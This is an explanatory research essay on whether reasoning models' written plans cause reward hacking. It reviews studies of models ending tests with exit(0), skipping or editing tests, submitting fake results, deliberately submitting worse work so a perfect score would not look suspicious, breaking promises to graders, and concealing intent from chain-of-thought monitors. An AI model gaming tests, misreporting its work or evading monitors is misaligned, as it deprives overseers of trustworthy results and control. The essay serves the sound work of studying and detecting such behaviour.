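When a model writes a plan to cheat and then cheats, the plan may not have caused the cheating. The same weights produce both, and the model might have cheated whatever it had written. Reading the plan more closely can't show whether it caused the cheating, because the words could be the same in either case.

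### Hacking plans in an OpenAI training run

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues studied a reasoning model while OpenAI was training it (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, 2025). The model had to change the code of software projects until all the unit tests passed. It often wrote openly that it meant to get around the task. In one episode it noted that a real solution would be hard and that it could "fudge" by making a checking function always return true. In another, which Rogero quotes, it concluded "Let's hack" after working out that the tests only checked what the program returned and that the program could therefore report success without running.

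Two exploits spread to nearly all the training tasks. One used the command exit(0) to end the program before all the tests had run. The other raised an exception that made the testing tool skip tests. Baker and colleagues asked a second language model, GPT-4o, to look for cheating, with and without access to the policy's reasoning.

| What GPT-4o could read | exit(0) episodes caught | Skipped-test episodes caught | Both together |
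|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Actions, outputs and reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% |

In at least 35% of these episodes, then, GPT-4o noticed the exploit only when it could read the reasoning. The reasoning is therefore very useful for catching exploits, but it can predict an exploit without causing it.

Baker and colleagues also argue that a written plan makes the exploit more likely. If the model has just written that a task seems hard and that it will try to skip some tests, skipping them is a more natural continuation than a real fix:

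P(exploit | plan) > P(honest fix | plan)

This is plausible, but the inequality compares two actions after the same plan. The model might have been just as likely to skip the tests without writing a plan, so showing that the plan has an effect would require comparing P(exploit | plan) with P(exploit | no plan) while keeping everything else the same.

Training updates would have reinforced the plan that the policy wrote before exit(0), along with the command itself. Later in training, the policy may have written the plan out of habit because earlier updates had reinforced it, though the plan could still cause the exploit in each episode.

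This explanation fits some other exploits less well. Baker and colleagues found episodes in which the model decompiled leftover files that contained the reference solution, or wrote its own version of an entire software library to replace the library's checking functions. These exploits depended on weaknesses in particular problems, so training had fewer chances to reinforce the exact steps, and the model's reasoning about the specific project probably contributed more.

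### How often models explain their exploits

Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* measured how often a model gives a reason when it cheats. Thirteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek had a command line, Python and a set of files, but no internet access. The tasks involved processing data, searching logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing files, and all could be solved honestly. Each model attempted 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of up to seven steps, in which later steps depended on earlier results. The system prompt didn't mention evaluation or monitoring.

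A program identified the runs that contained exploits by checking the record of commands and files, so an exploit counted even if it did not appear in the reasoning. This matters for the headline figure because a search of the reasoning would have found mostly the exploits explained there.

The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning straight after pretraining. The rate was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and pretraining but learned mainly from examples afterwards. Among models that show their reasoning, 72% of episodes with exploits contained an explicit rationale.

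The model's rationale for an exploit can be innocent. In a typical example from the log-searching tasks, the model notices a folder of metadata beside the logs and reasons that checking it first would be more efficient than scanning hundreds of megabytes. This explains why it opened the folder, but the model never mentions a grader and may not have realised that using the folder was cheating.

Another case is much better evidence of planning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a small model and report how well it performed. It read the script that checked submissions, inferred that the script never loaded the trained model, and submitted an empty model file with invented but plausible results. In its reasoning, it described this as prioritising a valid submission because time was short. The fake submission matched exactly what the script checked, which would be evidence of planning even without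 the written reasoning.

A monitor that reads only the reasoning would miss the other 28% of episodes, in which the model gave no rationale. The model may have planned the exploit without writing the plan down, carried out a routine learned in training, or left out a reason that seemed too obvious to mention. Some of these episodes may not have been exploits. When Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand, three were false alarms, in which the model had listed a folder's contents without using them. If 6% of all the episodes here were also false alarms, and none of those came with a rationale, they would make up about a fifth of the 28%.

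Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks, with the same exploits available. A successful honest solution to these typically took 23 tool calls instead of 12. Every model cheated more often on the harder versions, with o3's rate rising from 11.8% to 19.6%. The increase could mean that the models weigh the effort of honest work against the ease of cheating, a choice many of the rationales describe, or that they have a habit of cheating when they get stuck.

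### Exploits that the reasoning leaves out

Other experiments give more reason to distrust what models write. Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that models trained to use reward hacks rarely mentioned them in their chains of thought. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reinforcement learning can also make models rely more on hints in their prompts without a matching increase in how often they disclose it. Training can evidently reinforce an exploit without teaching the model to report it honestly.

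These findings seem to conflict with the open plotting in OpenAI's training run. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) suggests that both can be true because models often reveal their intentions when an exploit takes several steps of reasoning and a lot of exploration, but often don't in more direct settings. A model can copy an answer from its prompt without working anything out, but it can hardly decompile the right file without first finding out that it exists. Missing reasoning is therefore most surprising when the exploit is complicated.

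A second experiment by Baker and colleagues shows that a model can keep using an exploit after it stops writing out the plan for it. They trained a less advanced model that could edit the tests, although the prompt told it not to. An episode counted as cheating if the final code passed all the tests but failed some once the researchers undid the model's edits. GPT-4o, reading only the model's reasoning, was catching nearly all of the cheating by halfway through training.

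The researchers then trained another version that earned reward only if the tests passed and the reasoning did not set off the monitor. This version cheated less but still cheated often, and the monitor caught almost none of it. In one episode, the model discussed sensible ways to fix the code, then changed a test so that it would pass.

An exploit as simple as editing a test therefore didn't require an openly stated plan. The plans in the first version may still have had an effect, since the two versions had different weights and the second may have learned to cheat in a different way. Baker and colleagues describe the second version as hiding its intent. That may be right, but selection could also have removed the incriminating sentences without any intention to hide, much as it did with Ofria's digital organisms.

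### How early the reasoning earns the reward

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) calls an exploit *explicit* if it is visible in the chain of thought and *implicit* if the chain of thought looks like honest work. To study implicit exploits, the researchers trained small Qwen2.5 models on maths problems whose ID number was the correct answer. The models learned to write an ordinary-looking solution and finish with the number from the ID. The researchers confirmed this by putting a wrong number in the ID. If the model then failed, its earlier success had depended on the leaked answer.

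Their detection method, TRACE, can be used without knowing what the loophole is. It cuts the reasoning off at several points, makes the model answer immediately each time and records the average reward. As a made-up example, suppose the cuts come after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the reasoning. An honest solution might earn 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 1, which averages 0.34. A solution copied from the ID might earn 0.9, 0.9, 1, 1 and 1, which averages 0.96. TRACE uses the area under the curve of reward against length, which is close to this average. It flags a solution as cheating if its score is higher than the average for the same model before training. The researchers assume the model did not cheat at that stage.

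In one example, about the triangles that can be formed from the corners of a cube, the model could give the leaked answer from early in its reasoning when forced to respond. Its full solution still went through a calculation, reached a different number, appeared to correct itself and ended on the leaked answer, so the calculation did not produce that answer.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues measured detection with the F1 score, which combines the share of cheating that a detector finds with the share of its accusations that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1. In one test on maths problems, TRACE scored close to 1, while a much larger language model that read the reasoning levelled off at about 0.7. On programming problems, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the model that read the reasoning scored less than 0.1.

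If an answer forced early earns the reward, the rest of the text was unnecessary for earning it, but this doesn't show how the policy got the answer so soon. In another experiment, the grader accepted any negative number, and the policy learned to put a minus sign in front of its answers. TRACE detected this because the forced early answers were also negative. That would have happened whether the policy expected the grader to accept negative answers or added the sign automatically.

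TRACE also relies on cheating being quicker than honest work. Claude Opus 4.6 decrypted the BrowseComp answers only after hundreds of searches, so the reward would have come late and TRACE might have classified the episode as honest. TRACE also can't assess a policy that writes no reasoning. One small model, trained with a grader that accepted any program containing the word "else", stopped writing a chain of thought. The hack looks like a reflex, although a policy could also plan something so simple without writing it down.

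### What gradient fingerprints add

Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, look for a difference in how the network responds to its own reasoning. They measure this response with a *gradient*, which shows how each weight would have to change to make a given text more likely. Their method takes a prompt and the reasoning that followed, and calculates the gradient for a small set of extra weights attached to the five layers where the network's internal state changes most. It then compresses the gradient into a much shorter list of numbers, the fingerprint.

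An algorithm sorts the fingerprints into two groups. A reviewer reads the 16 examples nearest the centre of each group and decides which group represents cheating. The method then scores other episodes by which centre they are closer to. In the experiments, strong language models served as the reviewer.

| Task | F1 score with fingerprints | TRACE | Language model reading the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
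| Logic questions | about 80% | about 60% | about 40% |
| Programming | about 80% | about 60% | about 10% |

On maths problems with the leaked ID numbers, fingerprints detected cheating reliably from the earliest versions tested, before it became common. TRACE and the reader reached at most 53% and 43% in that period. Fingerprints did worse once more than 90% of the solutions were cheating, because the sorting algorithm tends to make groups of similar size. Using fingerprints to choose which solutions to train on reduced cheating and improved performance on the real task.

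These results are good evidence that two solutions can look equally honest to a reader but relate differently to the network's weights. They are weaker evidence about whether the policy planned the exploit. A fingerprint describes how training would change the network to make the text more likely, and it may be hard to work out from that how the network actually produced the text. The cheating group also includes behaviour that doesn't require thinking about a grader, since on the logic questions, for instance, a policy could earn reward by choosing whichever option was most often correct in training.

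### Signs of the grader inside the network

Researchers can also check a model's internal activity for signs that it represents a grader it never writes about. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity showed awareness of being graded in about 5% of the sampled reinforcement learning episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the response mentioned grading. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of Anthropic's safety report on the model, objects that monitoring the chain of thought misses reasoning that never reaches the text, and these episodes support that objection. But the 5% is a share of training episodes, not of exploits, so it does not show how often cheating involves unwritten awareness of the grader.

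Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic found that the model reasoned at significant rates about being graded, though not always in words. Its awareness of graders increased during training, varied across sets of coding tasks and was lower in settings that resembled ordinary use. Anthropic's analysis of the network also indicated that when the model took reckless or destructive actions for a user, it was aware that they were transgressive.

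A policy can represent its grader without using that information. *Steering* tests whether the representation affects behavior by strengthening or weakening a pattern of activity while the model runs. When Anthropic steered against grader awareness in Mythos 5, the model communicated differently in coding tasks. This suggests that grader awareness had been shaping what the model wrote, unless the steering also disturbed something else. The result doesn't show that this awareness leads to exploits.

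An online post, *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment*, bears more directly on cheating. Steering a model away from the idea of automated grading made it much more likely to play a game fairly. On tasks that came with grading instructions, it also became willing to give a better answer even when that answer would score lower. Steering towards the idea made the model think more about cheating but not cheat more, which counts against the assumption that such thoughts lead directly to cheating. According to the post, strong steering away from grading often changed how the model understood the game, so its fairer play is hard to interpret.

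### Telling the possible roles of reasoning apart

For the policy that replaces run_tests(), there are four possibilities:

- It writes that the grader will call its version of the function, and replaces the function because it has written this.
- It writes the same plan, but would have replaced the function anyway.
- It expects the replacement to pass and acts on that expectation, but never writes it down.
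- The name of the function triggers the replacement, and the policy has no expectation about the grader.

Each pair calls for an observation that would come out differently in the two cases.

| Possibilities to separate | Observation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A written plan that causes the exploit, and one that only accompanies it | Swap the plan for an honest one and let the policy continue | The exploit becomes rarer only if the plan was causing it |
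| A written plan that causes the exploit, and unwritten planning | Make the policy act without writing any reasoning | The exploit becomes rarer only if it depended on the text |
| A written plan that causes the exploit, and a reflex | Make the policy act without writing any reasoning | The exploit becomes rarer only if it depended on the text |
| A written plan that accompanies the exploit, and unwritten planning | Read the reasoning before the exploit | Only the first contains the plan |
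| A written plan that accompanies the exploit, and a reflex | Read the reasoning before the exploit | Only the first contains the plan |
| Unwritten planning, and a reflex | Tell the policy that the exploit will now fail | The exploit becomes rarer only if the policy was planning |

If a written plan has no effect, the last test is still necessary, because the exploit must then come from either unwritten planning or a reflex. Steering against the grader representation could serve the same purpose, as long as it doesn't make the policy less able to carry out the exploit.

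Swapping the plan also needs a control. Suppose the policy replaces run_tests() in 90 of 100 attempts after its own plan and in 10 of 100 after an honest one. The rate might have dropped just because the new text was unfamiliar, so researchers should also test a paraphrase of the original plan. If the policy still cheats about 90 times, the content of the plan matters. If the rate also falls after the paraphrase, the policy may depend on particular phrases that updates reinforced together with the exploit.

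Sometimes the details of an exploit suggest that reasoning shaped it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an episode in which an Anthropic model obtained the correct answers without permission and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A habit of copying answers would not explain why it made its work worse. Højmark and colleagues warn, however, that written reasoning often doesn't correspond clearly to the final action, and the versions of o3 they tested acted on what a grader wanted more often than they wrote about it.

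A plan that causes the exploit may still be a habit. If so, the policy may write and follow the same plan even after learning that the exploit will fail.

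## Does the exploit change when the policy's beliefs about the grader change?

Researchers can test whether an exploit is planned or habitual by changing what the policy expects of its grader, without rewarding any new behaviour. The simplest way is to state in the prompt, for example, that the grader now rejects replaced tests. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research tried something similar and found it unreliable. They then changed models' beliefs by training them on invented documents. A belief here means information that the model gives when asked directly and that can affect what it does.

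### What reward-seeking means

Højmark and colleagues define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They use "grader" broadly, to include a monitor watching a model after release. The CoastRunners boat earned many points but was not reward-seeking, because it did not represent whatever awarded them.

Reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately, as Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. A model may have learned to mark every difficult test to be skipped, without ever considering the grader. A reward-seeking model may do honest work as long as it believes that doing so earns the reward.

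The definition of reward-seeking covers models that seek the grader's approval for its own sake and models that seek it for another reason, such as avoiding retraining. A model can meet the definition on programming tasks but not in ordinary conversation.

### Why a notice in the prompt can mislead

In their prompt experiments, Højmark and colleagues gave models short Python problems. In each prompt, they also stated that the grader preferred one coding style and that another party, such as users, preferred the opposite. They then swapped the two preferences and measured how much the model's style changed to follow the grader's preference.

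The method could detect reward-seeking. Two versions of OpenAI's o3, saved early and late in a reinforcement learning run, both moved towards whatever the grader was supposed to prefer. But the results depended heavily on details of the prompt. GPT-5.5 moved towards the grader's supposed preference by 40 percentage points when users wanted the opposite, and by 19 when OpenAI's leadership did. When the researchers put a short label containing "subtle_bug" at the start of the user's message, the model moved away from that preference instead, by 5 and 9 points respectively.

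Højmark and colleagues think that models sometimes treat the stated conflict as a test and choose what they think the testers want. In one transcript, GPT-5.5's reasoning considers whether the grader's preference is a trap. Such clear cases were rare in the o3 versions, whose reasoning more often shifted between several ideas about the test. The later o3 version was also worse at following instructions in general, which would make it respond less to any notice.

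The prompt tests modelled on animal experiments can give ambiguous results. A policy that stops replacing run_tests() after reading a notice may have stopped because it expects the replacement to fail, or because it suspects that someone is checking whether it cheats. Both are beliefs about how it will be judged, but the researchers meant to change only the first.

### Training two copies on opposite documents

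The alternative, *contrastive synthetic document finetuning*, has four steps:

1. The researchers describe a fictional world in which, for instance, graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while OpenAI's leadership wants for-loops, which build it one item at a time.
2. A language model turns the description into thousands of documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. There are about 4,600 for each party.
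3. The researchers train one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Both copies attempt the same tasks, with prompts that mention neither party's preference, and the researchers count how often each copy uses list comprehensions.

The documents describe what graders and leaders want but never show AI models complying, so a copy can't simply imitate models it has read about. Two other pairs of styles serve the same purpose: single or double quotation marks, and two ways of handling errors. None of these styles makes a program more correct, so the model has little reason of its own to switch.

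The measure is a difference in log-odds, the scale used earlier for the effect of training updates:

gap = logit(rate when the grader prefers the behaviour) − logit(rate when the grader prefers the opposite)

Here logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), and the other party's preferences are always the reverse of the grader's. Log-odds make changes near 0% and 100% easier to compare with changes in the middle. A rise from 1% to 11% is 2.5 on the log-odds scale, while a rise from 45% to 55%, also ten percentage points, is 0.4.

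The most striking results come from a task in which the behaviour was dishonest. The model needed a file-editing tool to finish programming work, but could get it only by promising a supervisor never to use it. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing tasks by any means and an OpenAI leadership that demanded honesty. In the other set, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. The last column of the table is calculated from the published rates.

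| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

For the late version, 87% is odds of about 6.7 to 1, with a logarithm of 1.90, and 9% is odds of about 1 to 10, with a logarithm of −2.31. The gap is therefore 1.90 + 2.31, or about 4.2. Changing the documents multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 in the late version, but only by about 2 in the early one. (Højmark and colleagues smooth the rates slightly before taking logarithms, so that a rate of zero doesn't give an infinite result.)

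The late copy that learned that the grader rewards finishing broke its promise about as often as the late version had before reading any documents, while the late copy that learned that the grader rewards honesty almost stopped breaking it. This difference is expected if the late version already assumed that graders reward finished tasks. The second copy's change is also strong evidence that breaking the promise was not a fixed habit, since it happened before honesty had earned any reward in the task.

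Deference to the developer can't explain the drop to 9%, because in those documents the leadership wanted the task finished. In a second task, the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports. The gap was again small for the early version and large for the late version.

The promise task resembles situations in the documents, which specify whether a model earns reward for secretly breaking a rule or for admitting failure. The late version may therefore have applied a description it had learned without working out much about the grader. Both sets of documents also made the early version break its promise less often than before, probably because they discuss honesty so much, so the difference between two copies is more informative than either rate alone.

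### Why one set of preferences was not enough

Højmark and colleagues first tested documents about a single party on models they had trained to please a particular party. They expected each model to respond most to documents about the party it was trained to please, but the models' behaviour changed by roughly the same amount whichever party the documents described.

The models' reasoning showed why. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read documents about a fictional European law that required list comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership would want to comply with the law, so it used list comprehensions. Højmark and colleagues call this *belief transfer*. It isn't necessarily a flaw in their training method, since a model that wants to help users might reasonably infer that users like whatever graders reward.

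A small formula shows how the second party helps. Suppose that a preference of the grader's shifts the log-odds of a behaviour by g in the preferred direction, and that a preference of the users' shifts them by u. If documents mention only the grader but the model assumes that users agree, swapping the preference changes the log-odds by

2(g + u)

A model that cares only about users would still show a large change. If the documents give users the opposite preference, the change is

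2(g − u)

The gap is positive only if the grader has more influence than the users. A gap of zero doesn't mean the grader has no influence, since a model could give great weight to both. Højmark and colleagues therefore describe the gap as a relative measure, and add that a party they didn't include might influence the model more than any they tested.

### Checking the method on models with known targets

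To check the two-party version, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of OpenAI's language model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. For each copy, they had the model act for that party in tasks where the three parties wanted different things, and kept the episodes in which it did what its party wanted. They then rewrote the reasoning in those episodes so that pleasing the party seemed to be the model's own aim, and trained the copy on the result.

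On short Python problems, the method correctly identified which party each of the three copies was trained to please. For example, the copy trained to please the grader used list comprehensions 81 percentage points more often when the grader wanted them and users did not than when users wanted them and the grader did not.

The results were less clear for the copy trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three other sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training, because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and the extra training moved the copy towards users on all four sets. That is plausible, but it would be more convincing if a better-trained copy had favoured users on those three sets.

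The check shows that the method can recover a preference instilled by training. It is weaker evidence that the method recovers goals, because these copies learned by imitating examples, which Højmark and colleagues acknowledge probably taught them surface patterns more than deep preferences.

### What reinforcement learning changed

The o3 versions come from a run that trained the model's abilities but included no safety training. Højmark and colleagues tested four of them on 14 sets of programming tasks, looking only at coding style. On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest and latest versions, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. They estimate a probability of practically 100% that it grew in each case. The gap between two parties changed much less when neither was the grader.

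The gap between the grader and other parties clearly grew on short Python problems. On longer programming exercises, the probability that it grew was between 60% and 81%, depending on which party the grader was compared with. On problems that combined programming with moral dilemmas, the gap between the grader and users more likely shrank than grew. All the evidence of growth comes from a single training run.

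Later versions might have been better at recalling the documents. They mentioned the documents' contents more often, even when their reasoning was equally long. When Højmark and colleagues counted only the answers whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly, the average gap still grew, with a probability of at least 99.7%. This check is weaker than that probability implies, because on each of the ten sets added to the original four, it kept at most 1.1% of the early version's answers.

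The model's reasoning also complicates the claim that it sided with the grader against its developers. When the o3 versions mentioned the documents at all, they almost always mentioned the grader and hardly ever the other party. In many episodes, then, the model may have remembered only the grader's preference and not weighed the two preferences against each other. Its behaviour would still depend on its beliefs about the grader, but it would be weaker evidence that the model knowingly defied anyone.

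### Reward-seeking in models trained to hack

Two other models show a more direct link between exploits and beliefs about graders. Redwood Research had used reinforcement learning to train gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 on programming tasks with unit tests, and both had learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues were not involved in the training.

| Model | Average gap before training to hack | Average gap after |
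|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

These are differences in the percentage of answers that used list comprehensions, averaged over the three other parties, on the short Python problems only. The gaps usually grew for the other styles and tasks too, though not for Kimi K2.5 on the promise task. Redwood Research had independently formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster and reasoned about it more openly, which fits its larger increase.

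The documents never mentioned test files. If training had taught gpt-oss-120b only to edit tests, it would have no obvious reason to give more weight to a grader's preference about list comprehensions. The updates therefore seem to have strengthened something more general than the exploit, as the shared view predicts.

Højmark and colleagues changed the models' beliefs about coding style and measured the style of their code. They did not tell a model that edited tests would fail and then check whether it still edited them, so the experiment does not show whether the exploit itself depends on a belief about the grader. A model could choose quotation marks based on what it believes the grader prefers, but edit test files out of habit.

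After the document training, the two models attempted tasks with a test that no legitimate program could pass. The gpt-oss-120b hacker got that test to pass in 39% of attempts, compared with 16% for the model without hacking training. The Kimi K2.5 hacker edited the test file in 13% of attempts, compared with 0% without hacking training. Both hackers therefore still hacked after the document training, but nothing in the documents gave them a reason to stop.

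### What the document training may have disturbed

The method assumes that the documents change the intended beliefs and nothing else that matters. There is reason to doubt this, because Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that training a model on a narrow subject strongly biases its internal activity, and that researchers can work out the subject from those biases.

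Comparing the two copies removes some of this problem. Both read about the same parties and styles, so any effect that the two sets of documents share should largely cancel out. An effect that differs between them would remain, for example if one party's preferences were easier to believe. Højmark and colleagues argue that even such a difference could not explain why the gap grew between versions of o3, since every version read the same documents. However, later versions might have reacted differently to the same flaw.

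The study's own checks suggest that training on the documents weakens the disposition it is meant to measure. Before this training, the three copies of the model, each trained to please one party, did what that party wanted in 67% to 72% of new test cases. Afterwards they did so in 37% to 46%, although each still favoured its own party. The method may therefore underestimate how strongly a model seeks approval.

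A gap near zero on a new model is also hard to interpret, because it could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the documents had little effect. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training settings many times before the method worked reliably. Models could often state a preference when asked but failed to recall it while programming, especially in more complex tasks. More capable models might also recognise the documents as false.

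### Comparison with outcome devaluation

The document method has much the same structure as the experiments that made rats dislike the food they had worked for.

| | Outcome devaluation in rats | Opposite documents for a model |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | How much the rat wants the food | What the model expects the grader to reward |
| Where it changes | Away from the lever | Away from the test tasks |
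| What researchers compare | Rats that came to dislike the earned food or the free food | Copies with opposite beliefs |
| Reward for the new behaviour | None | None |

The main difference, shown in the first row, is that the documents change which behaviour is supposed to earn reward but leave the value of reward alone. The method is therefore closer to the tests that change what a lever press achieves. Nobody has made reward less attractive to these models. Documents could do this by claiming, for instance, that developers now delete all scores without reading them. A model that wanted high scores only to avoid retraining would then lose its reason to please the grader, while one that wanted approval for its own sake might not.

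The other difference is that the model's weights change between training and test. In this report's terms, the copies are new policies, so the experiment shows how each frozen copy behaves, not how the original adapts within an episode. The difference from the animal experiments is smaller than it seems, because a rat that learns to avoid a food has also changed physically. Importantly, in both cases the tested behaviour was never rewarded during the new learning.

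This result also complicates the causal test of goal-directedness, which most frozen policies fail because they cannot adapt when their actions have new effects. The late o3 version changed its behaviour to suit a different grader without any reinforcement learning under that grader. It needed training to do this, but the training only taught it to predict the text of documents and did not select for honest behaviour.

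Surprisingly, rats with more training sometimes became less sensitive to the value of the food, whereas o3 became more sensitive to what the grader would reward. This may be because the rats' training was less varied. A rat in these experiments presses one lever for one food, so a fixed response works every time. A language model trains on many tasks with different graders, and Redwood Research argued that these could all strengthen a motivation to get reward. A model trained for as long on one exploit might become less flexible, as the rats sometimes did.

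### Planning or a rule to do what the grader likes

A model might respond to its beliefs about the grader without planning. Suppose training had reinforced the rule "find out what the grader likes and do that". If the model then learned that graders like single quotation marks, it would use them. Its behaviour would change whenever its beliefs about the grader's preferences changed, even though it had never compared options or predicted a score.

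Research on animals has the same difficulty. The review *Predictive representations* (2024) points out that a system can pass the classic devaluation test without planning by using a *successor representation*. Such a system stores a forecast of which situations usually follow each choice and, separately, how good each situation is.

For example, the boat that could enter the lagoon would replace the single value of 2.7 for entering with a forecast that entering leads to circling, weighted 0.9, and a separate value of 3 for circling. If it learned that circling had become worthless, it would calculate 0.9 × 0 = 0 and choose the nearby target at once, without working through the consequences step by step. But if circling kept its value and the way from the lagoon's entrance to the targets became blocked, the boat's forecast would be wrong, and learning about the blockage from inside the lagoon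 would not correct it. A planner could combine the new fact with what it already knew about entering.

*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) similarly points out that, in a devaluation test, a language model can solve a simple task in many ways. Choosing a coding style is a very simple task because the model only needs to recall a preference and follow it, so the large gaps on these tasks are poor evidence of planning.

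The promise task is better evidence, because using the tool takes several steps and the model first has to gain access to it. In one transcript, the late version recalled that the leadership treats broken commitments as failures. It reasoned that if it gave up, the unit tests would fail and the grader would mark the attempt as a failure, so it made the promise and broke it. The model seems to have chosen this action because of the result it expected. But Højmark and colleagues selected the transcript as an illustration, and the written reasoning may not have caused the choice.

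A model following a rule to please the grader should behave differently from one planning to raise its score when pleasing the grader does not raise the score. Documents could describe a grader that likes list comprehensions but gives no marks for style. The rule-following model would still use them, whereas the planning model would have no reason to. A more flexible rule, such as "do whatever raises the score", would also give the model no reason to use them, but a model can follow that rule on unfamiliar tasks only by predicting how its actions will affect the score. Following the rule is then hardly different from pursuing the score as an end.

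Training could have selected for the rule itself. Turner later argued that reinforcement learning may strengthen language models' thoughts about reward, which could explain why o3 became more sensitive to graders during training. But the version from late in training could still have broken a particular promise because of what it expected the grader to reward.

### Whether exploits persist after they stop paying

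The most direct experiment would be to take a policy that had learned an exploit through reward, convince it that the exploit no longer works, and see whether it still attempts it. A brief search found no study that did this. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in testing language models, recommends that reports of reward hacking state whether the behaviour continues once the loophole is closed.

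The closest studies keep giving the policy feedback. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), researchers penalised a small model whenever they detected hacking during reinforcement learning. Hacking fell below 20%, and larger penalties also reduced it on other programming problems, from 38% to 15% on one set and from 14% to 3% on another. The penalties trained the policy to stop, so hacking would have fallen whether the exploit was a plan or a habit.

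*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) kept adding rules against the loopholes a model had found, over 100 rounds of training. Later outputs often looked more compliant but used the same underlying trick. The exploit persisted unless a new rule repaired the reward function itself, so wherever it persisted, it was still earning reward. Either a habit or a plan would have persisted under those conditions, so the result doesn't show which one the exploit was.

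There are a few hints that an exploit can outlast its usefulness. METR's policy, for example, tried to read contest answers that weren't there. Højmark and colleagues asked a copy of the gpt-oss-120b model that Redwood Research trained to hack simple questions about which coding style users prefer. In 23 of 96 answers, it gave no usable reply because it tried to consult an unavailable source, such as a code repository or the web. They attribute this to its training, which had taught it to look for information about its grader.

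Searching for a repository in a conversation that has none seems like a habit carried over from another setting. But the model may have wrongly believed that a repository existed, in which case searching was sensible. Telling the model beforehand that there was no repository would help separate these explanations, since it should then search only if it was acting out of habit.
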